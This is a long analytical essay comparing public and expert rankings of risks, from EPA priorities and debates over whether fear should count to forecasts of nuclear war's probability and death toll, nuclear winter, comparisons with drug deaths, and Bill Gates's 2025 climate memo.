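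Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the 1978 survey in *What makes risk acceptable*, with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. The ranking of perceived risks had barely changed (the correlation with the 1978 ranking was 0.83), and dread had more influence than before. Nuclear power scored 5.3 out of 7 for dread and alcohol 2.1. In 1978, respondents had wanted the biggest reductions in the risks they rated highest, but this was no longer true. Handguns ranked first for perceived risk, yet the average respondent found the current level of risk from them about acceptable. Only 33 of the 75 people rated risk, so the change may be partly noise, but it is a reason not to assume that people most want to reduce the risks they rate highest.

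Dread also bears on how to count mass deaths. Some analysts had proposed that an accident killing *N* people should count as *N*^α, with α above 1 because one large disaster shocks a society more than many small ones. With α = 1.5, one accident that killed 100 people would count as much as 1,000 separate deaths. Slovic and colleagues pointed to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania, which killed nobody immediately and probably very few people later, yet badly damaged the American nuclear industry. No value of α can explain that damage when the death toll is near zero. They suggested that the accident mattered because of what people learned from it about the accidents that might follow.

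### The EPA ranks its own problems

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found a similar gap when it compared the problems it was responsible for. In 1986 its head, Lee Thomas, set up a task force of about 75 senior managers and specialists. The task force's report, *Unfinished Business*, compared 31 problems by their risks of cancer, other illness, damage to ecosystems, and "welfare" effects such as damage to materials. The staff ranked the problems separately for each kind of risk and didn't combine the rankings. In EPA Journal's *Environmental Risk* (1987), Frederick Allen, a member of the task force, described the work and compared the results with polls from 1984 to 1986 in which the public had in effect ranked 15 environmental risks.

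| Problem | EPA staff, 1987 | Public's place out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium to low | 1 |
| Chemical plant accidents | Medium to low | 3 |
| Outdoor air pollution | High to medium | 4 |
| Pesticides in food | High to medium | 7 |
| Indoor air pollution | High for health, low for ecology and welfare | 10 |
| Global warming | Low for health, high for ecology and welfare | 15 |

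Allen thought the public and the staff had been answering different questions. The staff estimated harm to the whole country and ignored whether a risk was familiar, voluntary or fair. Toxic waste endangers the relatively few people who live near a dump, so its total harm to the country is modest. In the polls, 76% of people called chemical waste a most serious problem, but only 16% thought any was close enough to threaten their own health. By contrast, the staff ranked global warming high because it might harm the whole world, while most people had barely heard of it and found its effects remote and hard to picture.

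Experts were concerned about global warming before the public was, and more information narrowed the gap. Allen predicted that people would rank it much higher once they knew more about it. According to the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, polls in 1987 and 1989 showed that alarm about the greenhouse effect had risen more than alarm about any other environmental threat, though it still ranked well down the list. In 2025, a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries found that about two-thirds of adults in the typical country called climate change a major threat, roughly as many as said so of terrorism.

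Congress and the EPA had given the most money and attention to the problems the public feared most, and less to several that EPA staff thought worse. But the task force had ranked the risk that remained after existing controls. Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, a campaign newsletter, pointed out that a problem may rank low because the agency's work is keeping the risk low, much as a ban can hold down the total harm from a drug.

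Thomas's successor asked the agency's Science Advisory Board to review the findings, and 39 scientists, engineers and managers produced *Reducing Risk* (1990). *Reducing Risk* advised the agency to aim for the greatest reduction in risk and to give ecological damage as much weight as damage to health. It also advised the agency to use whatever freedom Congress left it to move money towards the worst remaining risks, and to do more to explain risks to the public. It placed climate change among the greatest ecological risks because warming would affect the whole planet and take a very long time to reverse.

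Getting the greatest reduction in risk means spending each additional dollar where it lowers risk most, as an economist would. According to LSU Law, *Unfinished Business* became "a cudgel" for people who wanted a cost-benefit test for every environmental protection. Thomas hadn't gone that far. He told the agency's journal that comparative risk couldn't be the only factor in a budget, and that the agency should also consider what the comparison left out, including whether a risk was voluntary and fairly shared.

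### Whether fear should count

Stephen Breyer, an American judge who joined the Supreme Court in 1994, thought the agency's experience showed the problems with setting priorities according to public fear. In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993) he argued that public alarm leads Congress to pass rigid laws, regulators then spend heavily on removing the last traces of a hazard, and the resulting publicity causes more alarm. He described a case he had heard about a waste dump in New Hampshire, where the parties disputed whether to spend $9.3 million on further cleaning. It would have let children eat small amounts of the soil on 245 days a year instead of 70, but the site was a swamp where no children played. Breyer wanted a small group of respected civil servants, insulated from politics, to set priorities across agencies.

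In a 2002 article, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the term "probability neglect" for the tendency to react to how bad an outcome would be with little regard for how likely it is. In a 2001 experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, subjects would pay about $7 to avoid a 1% chance of an electric shock and only about $10 to avoid a 99% chance. For a $20 loss, which stirs little emotion, the amounts were $1 and $18. If fear hardly changes when the probability rises ninety-nine-fold, a government can't use the strength of that fear to decide how much to spend. Sunstein accepted that fear is itself a harm and that a government may have to relieve it when informing people doesn't, but he wanted experts to judge the size of a risk.

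Slovic replied that experts have values too. Counting every death equally is a moral choice, because it gives the death of a worker who accepted a dangerous job for extra pay the same weight as the death of a child living next to the factory. The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette argued in *Risk and Rationality* (1991) that people exposed to a hazard have a right to consent to it and to a fair share of its benefits, and that no average can make up for the lack of either. Lay ratings of voluntariness, fairness and harm to future generations include information that a death count leaves out.

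In 2006 the law professor Dan Kahan, Slovic and others argued that Sunstein was mistaking disagreements about how to live for miscalculations of risk. In Kahan's studies, people tended to believe whichever facts about guns or climate fitted their group's values. In 2012 he and his colleagues found that Americans who scored highest on scientific literacy and numeracy were the most divided over climate change, which is evidence against the idea that better information brings agreement. Sunstein answered that a group can pass on a mistake as easily as a value. He was partly right, because people whose politics lead them to deny that the climate is warming are still wrong about the climate.

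*Determinants of priority for risk reduction* compared 122 members of a professional society for risk analysis with 150 other people. The experts gave lower probabilities, but how much action people wanted depended largely on how worried they were. Risk professionals may differ from the public more in the probabilities they estimate than in how they use those estimates to set priorities.

In *Priorities for Preventive Action* (2019), the political scientist Friedman studied the dispute using a much longer list of risks. American respondents compared 100 risks on how much harm they cause, how many people they kill, how worrying they are, how unfair they are to their victims, how responsible the government is for dealing with them, and how high a priority they should be. The table gives ranks out of 100, with 1 the highest. The last column is Friedman's ranking by recorded deaths, in which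 risks with none share 83rd place.

| Risk | Priority | Harm | Perceived deaths | Worry | Unfairness | Government's job | Actual deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | 3 | 58 | 51 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 73 |
| Nuclear war | 21 | 96 | 98 | 7 | 11 | 1 | 83 |
| Opioid and heroin overdoses | 27 | 10 | 6 | 32 | 68 | 18 | 20 |
| Climate change | 38 | 79 | 89 | 46 | 78 | 28 | 83 |

Friedman concluded that people's priorities depend mainly on which victims they think deserve protection and when they think the government should step in, and less on mistakes about the size of risks. Americans, for example, rank terrorism third for priority but only 51st for deaths, even though they somewhat overestimate its risk. Many scholars had assumed that this overestimate was why Americans want to spend so much on counterterrorism (over $100 billion a year).

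### Nuclear war and overdoses

Ranking by annual deaths, as the experts in the 1970s surveys did, puts nuclear war level with an attack by extraterrestrials, which was also on Friedman's list. Sunstein avoids this by ranking hazards by expected harm, but the probability in that calculation is also an expert's judgement. Experts can be badly overconfident when they have to go beyond their data. In 1976 the engineers Mary Ellen Hynes and Erik Vanmarcke asked seven leading specialists to predict the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail, and to give a range with a 50% chance of containing the answer. None of the seven ranges contained the actual height.

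The public's ranking of nuclear war is a better guide to its priority than the current death count. Friedman's respondents knew that nuclear war kills almost nobody at present, but they still ranked it seventh for worry and first among the government's responsibilities. Shrader-Frechette's argument about consent is also strongest for nuclear war, because a large one would kill people in countries that have no nuclear weapons and no say in their use. But lay judgement is a poor guide to how much to spend, because probability neglect means that people may feel much the same about a 0.25% annual chance and a 0.025% chance, though the expected deaths differ tenfold.

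People may also feel much the same about two million deaths and two hundred million. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton used "psychic numbing" to describe how Hiroshima survivors shut off their feelings to keep functioning, and Slovic later applied the term to the way sympathy fails to grow with the number of victims. In a 1997 experiment by David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and others, people thought it more worthwhile to save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp of 11,000 than the same number in a camp of 250,000. In the *N*^α formula, numbing corresponds to an α below 1. For a war that killed 200 million people, moving α from 1 to 0.9 cuts the weight nearly sevenfold, and moving it to 1.1 raises it by the same factor. Dread and numbing thus have opposite effects on α, and neither is obviously the right basis for choosing its value.

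Overdoses are a harder case for anyone who wants lay judgement to count. People don't underestimate them. Friedman's respondents ranked opioid and heroin overdoses sixth for deaths, above their true rank of twentieth, but only 27th for priority and 68th for unfairness to the victims. They ranked alcohol first of 100 risks for harm and 55th for priority. A government that followed these judgements would spend less to save a drug user than to save a victim of terrorism.

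The public's low ranking of overdoses rests partly on the belief that victims chose the risk, which is often wrong, though some people would defend the ranking as a view about personal responsibility. Somebody who buys a counterfeit painkiller containing fentanyl has not agreed to take fentanyl, and a person who has been dependent for ten years has much less choice than a first-time user. By Shrader-Frechette's standard of consent, many of these deaths are as involuntary as deaths from pollution, so her principle would give overdoses a higher priority than the public does. Respecting the values behind lay judgements can therefore mean overruling the judgements. On overdoses, Breyer and Sunstein have the better case, because the number of deaths is a fairer guide to priorities than opinions about who deserved to die.

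### Ranking after deliberation

In 2001, a group at Carnegie Mellon University, including Keith Florig, Baruch Fischhoff and Granger Morgan, published a method that tried to separate people's values from their factual mistakes by giving lay people the facts first. The organisers define the risks, choose the attributes that matter to people, and write a short summary of each risk in the same format. Each summary gives the expected deaths, illnesses and injuries, with their uncertainty. It also covers qualities identified in the psychological research, such as how many people one event could kill and how well scientists understand the risk.

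Each participant first ranks the risks by overall impression. Participants then weight the attributes, and the organisers calculate the ranking those weights imply, much as the drug panels did. Someone who gives deaths the most weight but has ranked a rare disease above car accidents can see the conflict and change either the ranking or the weights. Small groups then discuss the risks and try to agree on a ranking, and afterwards each member ranks them again in private.

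The group tested the method on 218 risk managers, who ranked health and safety risks to pupils at an invented middle school. Participants' two kinds of ranking matched reasonably well, and the match improved as they worked through the steps, which suggests the final rankings reflected considered views more than first reactions. The test doesn't show that the rankings were right, and risk managers are not typical citizens. The method also takes hours of each person's time, so it can't replace a vote, though it can inform a budget.

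The method would suit overdoses well, since a summary could give the death toll and describe dependence and contaminated supplies. Nuclear war would be much harder to summarise, because its probability is so uncertain that one careful group could rank it first and another near the bottom without either misreading the summary.

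## Nuclear war: estimating a harm that has no record

A summary of nuclear war like the ones the Carnegie Mellon group gave its participants would need two numbers that nobody has observed: how likely a war is in a given year and how many people it would kill. Researchers have estimated the likelihood mostly from past crises and expert opinion, and the death toll from Hiroshima and computer models of fires, climate and crops.

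### Quiet years and near misses

No two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war in the 77 years since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. If the chance of such a war is *p* every year, the chance of getting through 77 years without one is (1 − *p*)⁷⁷. If *p* is 4%, the chance of no war over the whole period is also about 4%, so an annual risk that high is hard to believe. If *p* is 1%, the chance of no war is 46%. It rises to 93% if *p* is 0.1%, and to 99% if *p* is 0.01%. The record counts against very high estimates of the annual risk but can't distinguish 1% from 0.01%.

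Some analysts try to estimate the risk by counting crises that could have led to war. In 2008 the cryptographer Martin Hellman counted three events in fifty years, or 6% a year, that might have set off a crisis as dangerous as the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. He guessed that one in three of these events would lead to such a crisis, and that 10% to 50% of those crises would end in the use of a nuclear weapon. Multiplying these rates gives a yearly probability of nuclear use between 0.06 × ⅓ × 0.1 = 0.002 (2 in 1,000) and 0.06 × ⅓ × 0.5 = 0.01 (1 in 100). Scouras (2020) gives the same figures in a corrected reprint of his review of the subject.

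Only the 6% is a count, and the last factor is the hardest to estimate. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, contrasts the estimates of two men who managed the Cuban crisis from the White House. President Kennedy told an aide that he had put the chance of the Soviets going to war at between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk at no more than 1 in 100 when he looked back 26 years later. Neither man knew when he made his estimate that a Soviet submarine had come close to firing a nuclear torpedo. That incident could be a sign that war was nearer than Kennedy thought, or that people tend to stop at the last moment. Either way, the odds in 1962 may be a poor guide to a crisis over Taiwan.

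The best-known gauge of nuclear danger is the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has set since 1947 to show how close the world is to "midnight". Scouras thinks it follows broad political trends but can't measure probability. Its keepers have never defined the scale, so nobody knows whether ten minutes to midnight means half the risk of five. They may also want to promote arms control, not just describe the danger. The Cuban missile crisis happened during a period when the clock showed the risk declining. Since 2007 its keepers have included climate change in the setting, so it can't be used to compare climate change with nuclear war.

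### Multiplying the steps

Engineers who study rare accidents often use fault trees. They start from the disaster and work backwards to the failures that could cause it. They multiply the probabilities of failures that must happen together, and add the probabilities of separate routes when any one would be enough. Adding is nearly exact when the probabilities are small.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a warning system produces a convincing false alarm once in ten years, that a serious crisis is under way 5% of the time, and that a leader who gets such an alarm during a crisis launches missiles 2% of the time. The probability of war by this route is then 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.01% a year. The analyst would add the figures for a deliberate attack, an unauthorised launch, escalation from a conventional war and other routes. The multiplication assumes that false alarms are no more common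 in a crisis than at other times. If forces on alert during a crisis set off five times as many, the probability is five times higher.

According to the National Academies, such an analysis is reliable only if it includes, at least in principle, every way the present situation could lead to the outcome. A route that nobody thought of adds nothing to the estimated risk. Congress asked a National Academies committee to examine the government's methods, and the committee reported in *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) that American agencies analyse many narrow questions about nuclear risk but seldom the overall risk of war.

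The National Academies' expanded edition, released in 2024, describes what officials use instead. Many rely on leaders' judgement, informed by intelligence, but intelligence agencies assess what adversaries intend and do not study how they would react to American plans. Other officials plan around a worst case or a most likely case, much as Britain's National Risk Register uses a reasonable worst-case scenario. The committee thought that a few scenarios could not reveal rare routes to disaster or the links between them.

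*Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, describes three workshops held in 2024 to test how far experts agree about the steps of escalation. At the workshops, 36 forecasters and specialists considered invented crises between the United States and China, Russia or North Korea. Each crisis began with 25 deaths, and participants estimated the chance that it would escalate through five further thresholds: a hundred more deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, nuclear use by the adversary in the region, nuclear use by the United States, and a nuclear strike on an American state.

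Because the probabilities of the steps are multiplied together, modest disagreements about each step become very large disagreements about the whole sequence. Giving each of the five steps a 10% chance implies odds of 1 in 100,000 for the sequence, while giving each a 1% chance implies 1 in 10 billion. For one Chinese scenario, the participants' estimates of all-out war differed by twenty orders of magnitude. One participant's figures implied about a 1 in 11 chance that the crisis would lead to all-out war, and another's implied about 1 in 10²¹. Estimates varied as widely among nuclear specialists as among professional forecasters.

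The typical participant also put 70% to 75% of the probability of all-out war on a single sequence of steps, but in every scenario participants named at least five different sequences as the most likely. They agreed more on where to intervene. Many expected an adversary to put its nuclear forces on alert before a hundred more people had died, so the Carnegie researchers suggested working on ways to prevent early alerts, which governments have neglected.

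### Surveys of experts

A government that can't calculate a probability can ask specialists to estimate it. In 2005 the office of Senator Richard Lugar asked 79 specialists for the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. Their answers ranged from 0 to 100%. Only 18 fell in the most common range, 1% to 9%. There was a second cluster between 50% and 59%, probably from people who had no idea. Scouras faults the survey for doing nothing to control bias and for not asking respondents to explain their reasoning. He also doubts that any one person is an expert on everything the question covers.

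Some estimates from that period are now old enough to test. In 2007, the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city at 20% a year. If he had been right, the chance of reaching 2026 without one would have been about 1.4%. Graham Allison and William Perry each gave nuclear terrorism a 50% chance within a decade, so the lack of an attack is weaker evidence against their estimates. Years without an explosion can discredit an extreme estimate, but nobody will be able to confirm a modest one within a normal career.

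### The forecasting tournament and the 2024 study

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, tried to improve on such surveys by including "superforecasters", people who did unusually well in earlier contests to predict political events. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists in various risks estimated the chances of several catastrophes.

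The median superforecaster put the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10% of humanity by 2100 at 4%, and the median nuclear specialist put it at 8%. Their median estimates for extinction caused by nuclear weapons were 0.074% and 0.55%. The organisers defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. Superforecasters rated extinction from artificial intelligence as more likely, at about 0.4%, and AI specialists put it at about 3%.

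Dividing the extinction medians by the catastrophe medians suggests that superforecasters thought about one in fifty of these enormous wars would end humanity, and nuclear specialists about one in fifteen. These ratios are rough, because the median respondent on one question may not be the median respondent on the other.

The organisers paid people to persuade each other, hoping that argument would bring the two sides together. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely moved either side, so the gap is unlikely to come from facts one side had not heard.

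Only 12 nuclear specialists answered the nuclear question, so the institute ran a larger study with the Open Nuclear Network, which works to reduce nuclear risk. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 specialists and 41 superforecasters how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median specialist said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. A sample of the American public said 10%. The abstract for an October 2025 seminar on the study at Harvard's Belfer Center, *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, gives the same expert medians.

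The table converts these forecasts into annual rates, assuming the risk is the same every year. Williams and colleagues calculated the rates for the earlier surveys, and the same method gives the rates for their own study.

| Who answered | Event | Median | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79 security specialists, 2005 | Any nuclear attack within 10 years | 20% | 2.2% |
| 11 nuclear specialists, 1997 | Nuclear weapons used in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.68% |
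| 110 specialists, 2024 | More than 10 million dead by 2045 | 5% | about 0.25% |
| 41 superforecasters, 2024 | More than 10 million dead by 2045 | 1% | about 0.05% |
| 12 nuclear specialists, 2022 | At least 10% of humanity dead by 2050 | 3.4% | 0.12% |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | At least 10% of humanity dead by 2050 | 1.8% | 0.06% |

Much of the spread comes from the estimates covering different events, since a single bomb is likelier than a war that kills 800 million people. But the superforecasters' figures are inconsistent. They imply a slightly higher annual rate for a war that kills a tenth of humanity than for one that kills more than 10 million people, even though any war that does the first also does the second. The two groups answered in different years and may have had different members, which could explain some of the inconsistency. Differences of this size between medians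 are probably noise.

Group medians also look steadier than the individual forecasts behind them. Forecasters in *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a project on nuclear risk in 2022, gave a full-scale nuclear war a 0.35% chance of beginning that year, which they considered similar to the annual risk during the Cold War. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear explosion over London in the following month. Their estimates spanned seven orders of magnitude, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

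### Deaths from blast, fire and fallout

Researchers have a little more evidence for estimating direct deaths, from the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. They take the share of people who died at each distance from the Hiroshima explosion, adjust it for larger bombs, and apply it to maps of where people live. The main uncertainty is what the attackers would target, because weapons aimed at missile silos in thinly populated areas would kill far fewer people than the same weapons aimed at cities.

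Scouras also considers electromagnetic pulse, the burst of energy from a high-altitude explosion that can damage electrical equipment. Its effects could range from minor disturbances to the collapse of a country's electric grid. A long collapse would kill people because water supplies, hospitals and refrigeration would fail.

The most widely quoted estimates of both direct deaths and famine come from a 2022 *Nature Food* paper by Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues. Three of its six scenarios cover most of the range.

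| War | Soot in the upper atmosphere | Direct deaths | People without food two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 weapons of Hiroshima's size | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 500 weapons, each about seven times as powerful | 47 million tonnes | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States, its allies and Russia, 4,400 weapons | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

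The middle scenario involves more weapons than India and Pakistan have, which is about 350 combined. But in every row, famine kills many more people than the bombs do, mostly in countries that took no part in the war. Whether this would happen depends on a chain of steps from burning cities to failed harvests, which scientists have argued about since 1983.

### The nuclear winter dispute

Nuclear winter is the cooling that would follow if soot from burning cities blocked sunlight for years. The amount of soot depends on the area burned, the fuel per square metre, and the share of that fuel that becomes soot. A Hiroshima-sized bomb might burn about 13 square kilometres. If a dense city has 200 kilograms of fuel per square metre and 2% of it becomes soot, the fire produces 52,000 tonnes. If rain removes a fifth of the soot as it rises, about 42,000 tonnes remain, and a hundred such fires leave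 about 4 million tonnes. A city with a tenth as much fuel per square metre would produce a tenth as much soot.

The sharper disagreement is about how high the smoke would rise. Rain washes soot out of the air within weeks below about 12 kilometres, but there is almost no rain above that height, so soot can stay for years. Sunlight also heats the black soot, which warms the surrounding air, and the warm air lifts the soot higher. A small difference in how high the smoke first rises can therefore determine whether the war changes the climate.

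In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, simulated the fires from a war between India and Pakistan with 100 small weapons. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not much less than the 5 million that earlier studies had assumed. But nearly all of it stayed below 12 kilometres, and none of their runs based on simulated fires produced a nuclear winter. When they instead placed 5 million tonnes of soot between 9 and 13 kilometres up, they found about the same cooling as the earlier studies. The two sides therefore broadly agree about how soot at that height would affect the climate, but disagree about whether it would rise that high.

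Robock and two colleagues replied in 2019 that the Los Alamos team had based its model city on a part of Atlanta that had much less to burn than the centre of a South Asian city, and had stopped the simulated fire too early. The Los Alamos team answered that a run with more fuel still sent little soot high enough to cause lasting cooling. In 2020 scientists at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, found that the result depended on how densely the fuel was packed. Only fires in densely built districts, rather than in suburbs with less to burn, could send up enough soot to cool the planet for several years.

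Real fires provide evidence for both sides of the nuclear winter debate. Smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells in 1991 stayed low, although the astronomer Carl Sagan, who had helped introduce the idea of nuclear winter, had warned that it might rise and disturb the climate. Smoke from Canadian forest fires in 2017 rose from about 12 to 23 kilometres over two months, which shows that sunlight lifts soot once it is high enough. Neither case closely resembles a whole city burning at once.

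Even if the soot reaches the stratosphere, the number of deaths depends on how people respond to the loss of food. Xia and colleagues used a climate model to simulate the soot's effect on the weather, then used the results in models of crops and fisheries. In the simulations, 5 million tonnes of soot reduced calories from the main crops by 7% on average over five years. With 47 million tonnes they fell by up to half, and with 150 million by about 90% in the third and fourth years.

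To turn lost harvests into deaths, the team assumed that international trade stops and that each country feeds as many of its people as it can at 1,911 calories a day, while the rest get nothing. If the world instead shared its food equally, ate the crops it now feeds to animals and wasted no food at home, the team's figures show about 2,380 calories a day for everybody in the second year with 47 million tonnes of soot. The 2.5 billion deaths forecast in that scenario therefore depend on hoarding and collapsed trade as much as on the weather. Extrapolating between the team's scenarios suggests that food would run short even with perfect sharing at about 84 million tonnes of soot.

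Perfect sharing of food after a nuclear war is unlikely. Farmers could switch to hardier crops, which the models do not include, but they would also be short of the fuel and fertiliser that the models assume they still have. With 150 million tonnes of soot, even perfect sharing would provide only 1,080 calories per person a day, so the outcome in that scenario depends less on politics.

In 2025 a National Academies committee reviewed this chain for Congress in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*. It followed the effects from the choice of targets through fire, smoke, climate and ecosystems to society, and found large gaps in knowledge, including about how much fuel modern cities contain and how high their smoke would rise. The committee recommended more data and coordinated comparisons between models, but did not settle the argument between Los Alamos and Robock's group.

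In December 2024, the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel to assess the effects of nuclear war. The panel's report is expected in 2027, according to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The panel's 21 experts work in seven groups, and their work was still under way in November 2026, according to Pugwash (2026), the scientists' organisation for arms control.

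Tomonaga, a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki and one of the panel's deputy chairs, told reporters he hoped science would show that nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", The Japan Times reported. Readers of the final report may reasonably want to know how the panel tested a conclusion that one of its leaders held at the outset.

### Catastrophe or extinction

Scouras says nuclear war would clearly be a global catastrophe but is equally clearly not an existential risk. His case is partly historical. In 1942 physicists on the American bomb project wondered whether an explosion could set fire to the atmosphere, and calculated that this was virtually impossible. In the 1950s people feared fallout that would poison the whole planet, as in Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach*, but fallout turned out to be limited in area and duration. In the 1970s they worried about the ozone layer,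 and since 1983 they have worried about nuclear winter, which few scientists regard as a threat of extinction. Scouras suspects that some campaigners exaggerate because they think extinction makes a better argument for disarmament. He accepts that a war could kill billions and set civilisation back by centuries, but sees no credible scenario in which nobody survives to repopulate the earth.

Several recent publications disagree. The editorial *Ending Nuclear Weapons Before They End Us* (Abbasi, 2025) warns that even a fraction of present arsenals could cause "a severe mass extinction event". The National Academies, in a footnote, call nuclear weapons "an existential threat" without arguing the point. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health concluded that nuclear war followed by famine carried a "non-zero"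 risk of human extinction this century. The commission relied on the 2022 tournament for its odds.

None of this refutes Scouras. A mass extinction of other species could leave human survivors, and almost any large disaster has some chance of killing everyone. Xia and colleagues' results make human extinction look remote, because even with 150 million tonnes of soot, Australia's harvests and fish catch rise by 24% in the second year. Luke Oman, a climate scientist who worked with Robock on nuclear winter, guessed that a war on that scale would have between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending humanity. The tournament's medians imply a chance at least a hundred times higher for wars that could be much smaller.

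But "no credible scenario" is too strong a claim for somebody who also thinks the consequences of a large war are highly uncertain. A very small probability fits his evidence better than zero. He also argues mainly about whether anybody would survive, and less about whether survivors would rebuild, which matters for the wider sense of "existential". How much a 1 in 10,000 chance should count in a ranking depends on the value placed on future generations, which is central to how 80,000 Hours ranks problems.

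### The break-even probability

For deaths among people now alive, a simple calculation shows what a ranking of nuclear war against drugs depends on. If drugs kill *D* people a year and a nuclear war would kill *N*, the expected deaths are equal when the annual probability of war is

*p* = *D* / *N*.

The WHO attributed about 600,000 deaths to drug use in 2019. If a nuclear war would kill 300 million people, a round number a little below Xia and colleagues' estimate of direct deaths in a war between the United States and Russia, its expected deaths per year would match that toll at an annual probability of 0.2% (600,000 / 300,000,000). At any higher probability, nuclear war has the higher expected harm. The table varies both the probability and the death toll, including 27 million deaths for a small war in South Asia without famine and 5 billion for a large war with famine.

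| Yearly deaths to match | War kills 27 million | War kills 300 million | War kills 5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct drug deaths only, 172,500 | 0.64% | 0.06% | 0.003% |
| UNODC's total for drugs, 492,000 | 1.8% | 0.16% | 0.01% |
| WHO's total for drugs, 600,000 | 2.2% | 0.20% | 0.012% |
| Drugs, alcohol and tobacco, 11.1 million | 41% | 3.7% | 0.22% |

The break-even point changes little between the UNODC and WHO figures. It varies 185-fold with the size of the war, and including alcohol and tobacco raises it about twentyfold. Switching from deaths to DALYs barely changes it, because UNODC's 29 million lost years come to about 59 for each drug death, and a thirty-year-old killed in a war would lose 58.

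To compare the forecasts with these thresholds, the probability and the deaths must refer to the same kind of war. The 2022 tournament asked about wars that kill more than a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. The superforecasters' 0.06% a year therefore gives a minimum of roughly 500,000 expected deaths annually, almost the same as UNODC's drug toll, and the nuclear specialists' 0.12% gives a minimum of nearly a million. The 2024 study asked about wars that kill more than 10 million people. The specialists' 0.25% matches the drug toll if such wars kill about 200 million people on average. The superforecasters' 0.05% matches it only if such wars kill about a billion on average, which would almost certainly require a famine.

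On these figures, expected deaths from nuclear war are at least comparable with those from illegal drugs, and probably well below those from alcohol, tobacco and drugs together unless a large war brings famine. Using the median forecast may understate expected deaths from nuclear war. Suppose five forecasters give annual probabilities of 0.01%, 0.05%, 0.05%, 0.2% and 2%. The median is 0.05%, but someone who trusts all five equally should calculate expected deaths from the mean, 0.46%, which is about nine times higher. However, the mean depends mostly on the highest forecast, which may come from the least careful forecaster.

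Deciding where to spend the next dollar requires an estimate of how much harm it would prevent, as well as the expected toll. Williams and colleagues asked about a secure crisis communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states. The median specialist thought the network would cut the risk of a war that killed more than 10 million people by 25%, and that $500 million of funding would raise the chance of getting it built from 15% to 25%. With a 5% risk of such a war by 2045, the funding would reduce that risk by 0.10 × 0.25 × 0.05, or 0.125 percentage points. At the minimum of 10 million deaths, that saves 12,500 lives on average, at $40,000 each. The superforecasters' medians give about $420,000 each, far below the several million dollars that American regulators are willing to spend to prevent one death. Specialists in nuclear policy may overrate nuclear policies, but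 the estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of ten or more for the network to be poor value.

Cutting the number of nuclear weapons might raise or lower expected deaths. Scouras points out that deterrence depends partly on the fear that any use of nuclear weapons could end in a holocaust, so smaller arsenals might make war less deadly but more likely. A treaty that halved the deaths from a war would raise expected deaths if it more than doubled the chance of one.

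## Bill Gates's 2025 climate memo and the argument over extinction

Scientists and politicians have compared climate change with nuclear war for decades. In June 1988 a conference of scientists and officials in Toronto declared that the ultimate consequences of climate change could be "second only to a global nuclear war". Kemp, Xu and colleagues quote that line in *Climate Endgame* (2022) and complain that researchers still know little about how a climate catastrophe would unfold.

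By 2025 some influential people wanted to give climate change a lower priority. American intelligence agencies left it out of their annual threat assessment that March. In October Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft and a major funder of global health and clean energy, published an open memo to the governments preparing for that year's UN climate summit in Brazil.

### The memo's argument

Gates (2025), in *Three tough truths about climate*, argued that climate change is a serious problem but won't end civilisation, and that warming "will not lead to humanity's demise". He blamed a "doomsday view" for an excessive focus on near-term emissions targets. He also argued that global temperature is a poor measure of progress, because it doesn't show whether people can afford food or reach a clinic, and that health and prosperity are poor countries' best defence against a hotter climate.

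Gates still supported cutting emissions. He wrote that preventing every tenth of a degree of warming is hugely beneficial, and he wanted more investment in making clean steel, cement and jet fuel as cheap as the polluting kinds. His main complaint was about aid to the world's poorest people, which even at its peak was less than 1% of rich countries' budgets and is now shrinking. Gavi, a fund that buys vaccines for poor countries, will have 25% less for the next five years than it had for the last five. By Gates's figures, it has spent $22 billion since 2000 and prevented 19 million deaths, or about $1,160 per death prevented.

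His argument can be set out in six steps:

1. Climate change will not end humanity, and people will be able to live well in most places.
2. Poverty and disease do more harm to the world's poorest people than climate change does, and will continue to.
3. The money for helping those people is limited.
4. Vaccines, malaria control and better farming improve more lives per dollar than many of the climate projects that aid now pays for.
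5. Aid should go where it improves lives most.
6. Aid should therefore move from those climate projects to health and farming.

Gates's conclusion follows from his claims about limited money, value per dollar and the purpose of aid, so removing the claim about humanity's survival would not weaken the conclusion. Even if warming had a one in a thousand chance of ending humanity, vaccines would still be the better use of the money if no project an aid budget could fund would noticeably change that chance.

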